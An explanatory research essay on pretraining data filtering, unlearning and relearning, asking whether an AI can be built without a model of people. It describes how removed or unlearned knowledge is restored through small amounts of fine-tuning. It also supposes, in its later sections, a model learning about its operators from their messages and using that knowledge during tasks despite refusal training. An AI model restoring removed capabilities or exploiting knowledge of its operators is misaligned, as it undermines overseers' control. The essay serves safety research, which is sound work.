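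Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights by filtering their training data. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, which could cut a sentence on disease from a page about farming and keep the rest. Removing tokens worked much better. It left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed documents. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

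When fine-tuned on medical articles, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase that knowledge. But Marosi and Antal report that less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens was enough to restore the lost ability.

Suppressing a subject during pretraining can make it harder to learn later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At a billion weights, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical articles as a model trained only on filtered data to match one trained on unfiltered data.

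Filtering was less durable in protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed one broad group of proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The filter reduced performance more in larger models, as it had for medicine. But further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for no more than about $80 of computing time even in the largest model.

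Researchers disagree about whether larger models need proportionally less data for relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to relearn, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Marosi and Antal removed whole subjects from small models and saw no trend with size.

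### Relearning as a test of ignorance

A low score can mislead, for example when the test uses language unfamiliar to the model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights only on English texts from 1700 to 1913. On HellaSwag, a four-option test about how everyday situations continue, it scored 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web pages. The researchers then kept only questions on timeless activities such as cooking and had a general model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose. The 1913 model's score rose to 40.0% and GPT-2 XL's fell to 41.2%, so most of the gap seems to have come from style. A code model may do badly on stories for the same reason.

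In other cases the knowledge remains but is suppressed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on a set of questions fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning. Clever prompts, attempts to trick the model and related information in the prompt all failed to bring the answers back, but a little further training brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

A model can also be close to learning something without showing it in its answers. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that had never trained on a skill and still scored near the bottom on it, and tried to predict which of the two would learn it faster. Predictions based on their scores were correct 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on a measure of general progress, which uses how well a normally trained model does at the same stage, were correct 85% of the time.

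Relearning speed is therefore more informative than the score about whether a model lacks knowledge. A tester trains the model on a small amount of text about the missing subject and counts the tokens it needs to reach a set score. The tester then repeats this with a model that starts from random weights and with a similarly trained model that has certainly never seen the subject. In the chess experiments, models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and lost it. The difference was much smaller for a grammar skill that unlearning had only partly removed.

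In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrain an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test it on others, so the retraining can't supply the answers. On a set of random birthdays, recovery was high after one unlearning method and below 35% after two others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses harmless text for the retraining. Ideally, unrelated text shouldn't bring back the removed knowledge, but it often does.

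Combined with the false rule from the chess study, these tests allow four readings:

| What happens in further training | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The model learns no faster than one with random weights | It knows little that helps with the subject |
| It learns faster, but learns a false version just as fast | It is good at learning in general |
| It learns the true version much faster than the false one | It already has related knowledge |
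| It recovers facts that the further training left out | Those facts were still in its weights |

A test for knowledge about people could compare how fast a model learns real stories and stories in which the feelings are swapped, so that people are pleased when their guests cancel and upset when they arrive. A model that learns the real stories much faster already has some knowledge of how people feel.

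However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data without some of its rules. They usually relearned the missing rules much faster than a new network could, but this advantage disappeared after very long training. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression. For the same reason, models whose knowledge was actively suppressed, as in the *DETER* experiment, could seem to have less of it than they do.

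*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues more generally that filtering out all the data on a subject doesn't determine how fast a model will later learn it. The weights contain no information about the removed documents, but the remaining data may still help the model learn the subject. The researchers also slowed a model's later learning by quickly altering the weights of its attention layers, which left all its answers the same. Relearning speed therefore depends on how easy a model is to train as well as on what it knows.

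### Do these results carry over to people?

Text about Rust or medicine has its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find most of it. Knowledge about people is harder to filter out because it has no distinctive vocabulary. A bug report can teach a model that users get impatient, that they often don't read the manual, and that polite requests work better than angry ones, without containing any word a filter would look for.

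In the chess study, models learned part of what they knew about escaping check from other positions in which a king was in danger. When Marosi and Antal also stopped the models from learning from those positions, the models learned 63% less of the skill from the rest of the corpus. Removing the same number of random positions had about half that effect. A developer can exclude the related material for a chess rule, but the material related to people includes most of what anyone writes.

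Models can also sometimes combine scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. It already knew about Paris from pretraining, so this is not evidence that a model could work out what human life is like without any prior knowledge of it. It does suggest that removing the documents that state a fact is not enough to keep a model from learning it if the model knows the background.

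The 1913 model comes closest to testing a restriction that affects every subject. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from 54 billion tokens of old text, but the model had still learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Libraries often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter. These leaks affected at most 0.6% of events after the cutoff, even by a generous standard. But the model could correctly describe and date only 6.2% of events from before the cutoff, so it would probably have missed many later ones even if they had been in its training data.

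Luo and colleagues also warn that modern social values may have leaked in, which would be much harder to detect than a date. If it is hard to filter text by date, even though most books carry one, it will be harder to filter out social knowledge, because nobody labels it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as offensive language. Earlier attempts to make models safer by removing offensive text had given mixed results. Knowledge about people includes both types. A filter might keep out a particular scientist's biography or the findings of a psychology experiment, but it would do much less to keep out the general sense that people want approval, forget things and dislike waiting.

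O'Brien and colleagues also think the hardest part of restoring dangerous knowledge to a model would be collecting good training text, since the materials they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Restoring knowledge about people wouldn't pose that problem, because text about people is the easiest kind to find.

Most of these studies assume an opponent who has the weights and wants to restore the removed knowledge, but the developer of an AI meant to have no model of people can keep the weights private and never supply the missing text. The remaining danger is that the model learns about people from what it reads while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well on the removed subject. A model that has never read about people could similarly learn a good deal about its operators from their messages, if it could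 understand what they wrote.

### Three designs and their costs

A developer could keep real code and remove as much human language from it as possible. Comments, discussions and documentation are easy to locate, so simple rules could catch most of the 200 billion tokens without a classifier to judge each passage's topic. The developer would also have to replace identifiers and messages to users with meaningless text.

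The biggest loss would be the ability to take instructions in words. A programmer couldn't ask for "a function that sorts orders by date" and would have to supply example inputs and outputs, or a formal description a computer can check. The model also couldn't explain its work, which would make review harder. Removing the documentation would probably also weaken its skill with software that serves people, such as booking systems, much as the models trained without medical text got slightly worse at biology. Rathi and Radford found that very aggressive filters lower performance across the board.

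In return, the developer gets a model that starts out knowing very little about people and should learn about them more slowly than one that has unlearned what it knew. But the structure of the code would remain, and the chess and Rust results suggest that a strong enough model could catch up after training on only a little text.

A developer could avoid real documents and train only on formal or synthetic material, such as mathematical proofs, simulated physics or games. But such data can still contain information about people, and whether it does depends more on who or what produced it than on how it is written. Marosi and Antal generated their Othello games by choosing legal moves at random, so those games contain no trace of a player's habits. Their chess games were played by people on a website, and the models learned to predict those people's moves.

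If a program generates the training data, the developer can read the program and know exactly what the data contains, which isn't possible with filtering. This approach also has the largest drawbacks of the three. The model learns nothing from the scientific literature or existing software, and it can't take instructions in words. People would have to state every goal formally, and a mistake in the statement would go unnoticed because the model has no information about what they meant. An ordinary language model could translate their requests, but the whole system would then include a model of people again. This design suits narrow problems with answers that a computer can check, but it's hard to see how it could produce a general scientific assistant.

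The most practical way to limit a model's social knowledge is to let it learn ordinary language from manuals and papers while removing text about people's lives, relationships and opinions. The model can still take instructions in words. Partial filtering falls well short of this, since Galactica did well on psychology and sociology exams despite Meta's filter.

Fine-tuning such a model to follow instructions could also bring back what the filter removed. Luo and colleagues found a way to limit this by taking every answer from texts published before 1913, adding only words from a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". A general model still wrote some of the instructions, which people then checked. In a comparison on 376 requests, one version of their model won 46.5% of the time against a similar historical model trained on freely written modern answers. A developer could do the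 same with answers from technical manuals, and the model could still follow simple requests almost as well.

A developer who filters out knowledge about people gives up the model's grasp of what people mean but don't say. Someone who writes "the report is due at noon and the chart is still wrong" wants the chart fixed first, and a model needs some idea of the writer's situation to infer that. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that, in language models, working out what others believe or want is functionally integrated with understanding what they imply. If so, removing one damages the other, and a model that follows vague requests well has already learned some of what the filter was supposed to keep out.

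The developer could also train the model to decline questions about people. Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge could still tell medical text from other text, and that the models trained with token removal learned to decline medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model. A model with limited social knowledge might learn to decline questions about people in the same way. Refusals would stop it from giving advice on how to persuade someone, but not from using what it knows about its operators during other tasks.
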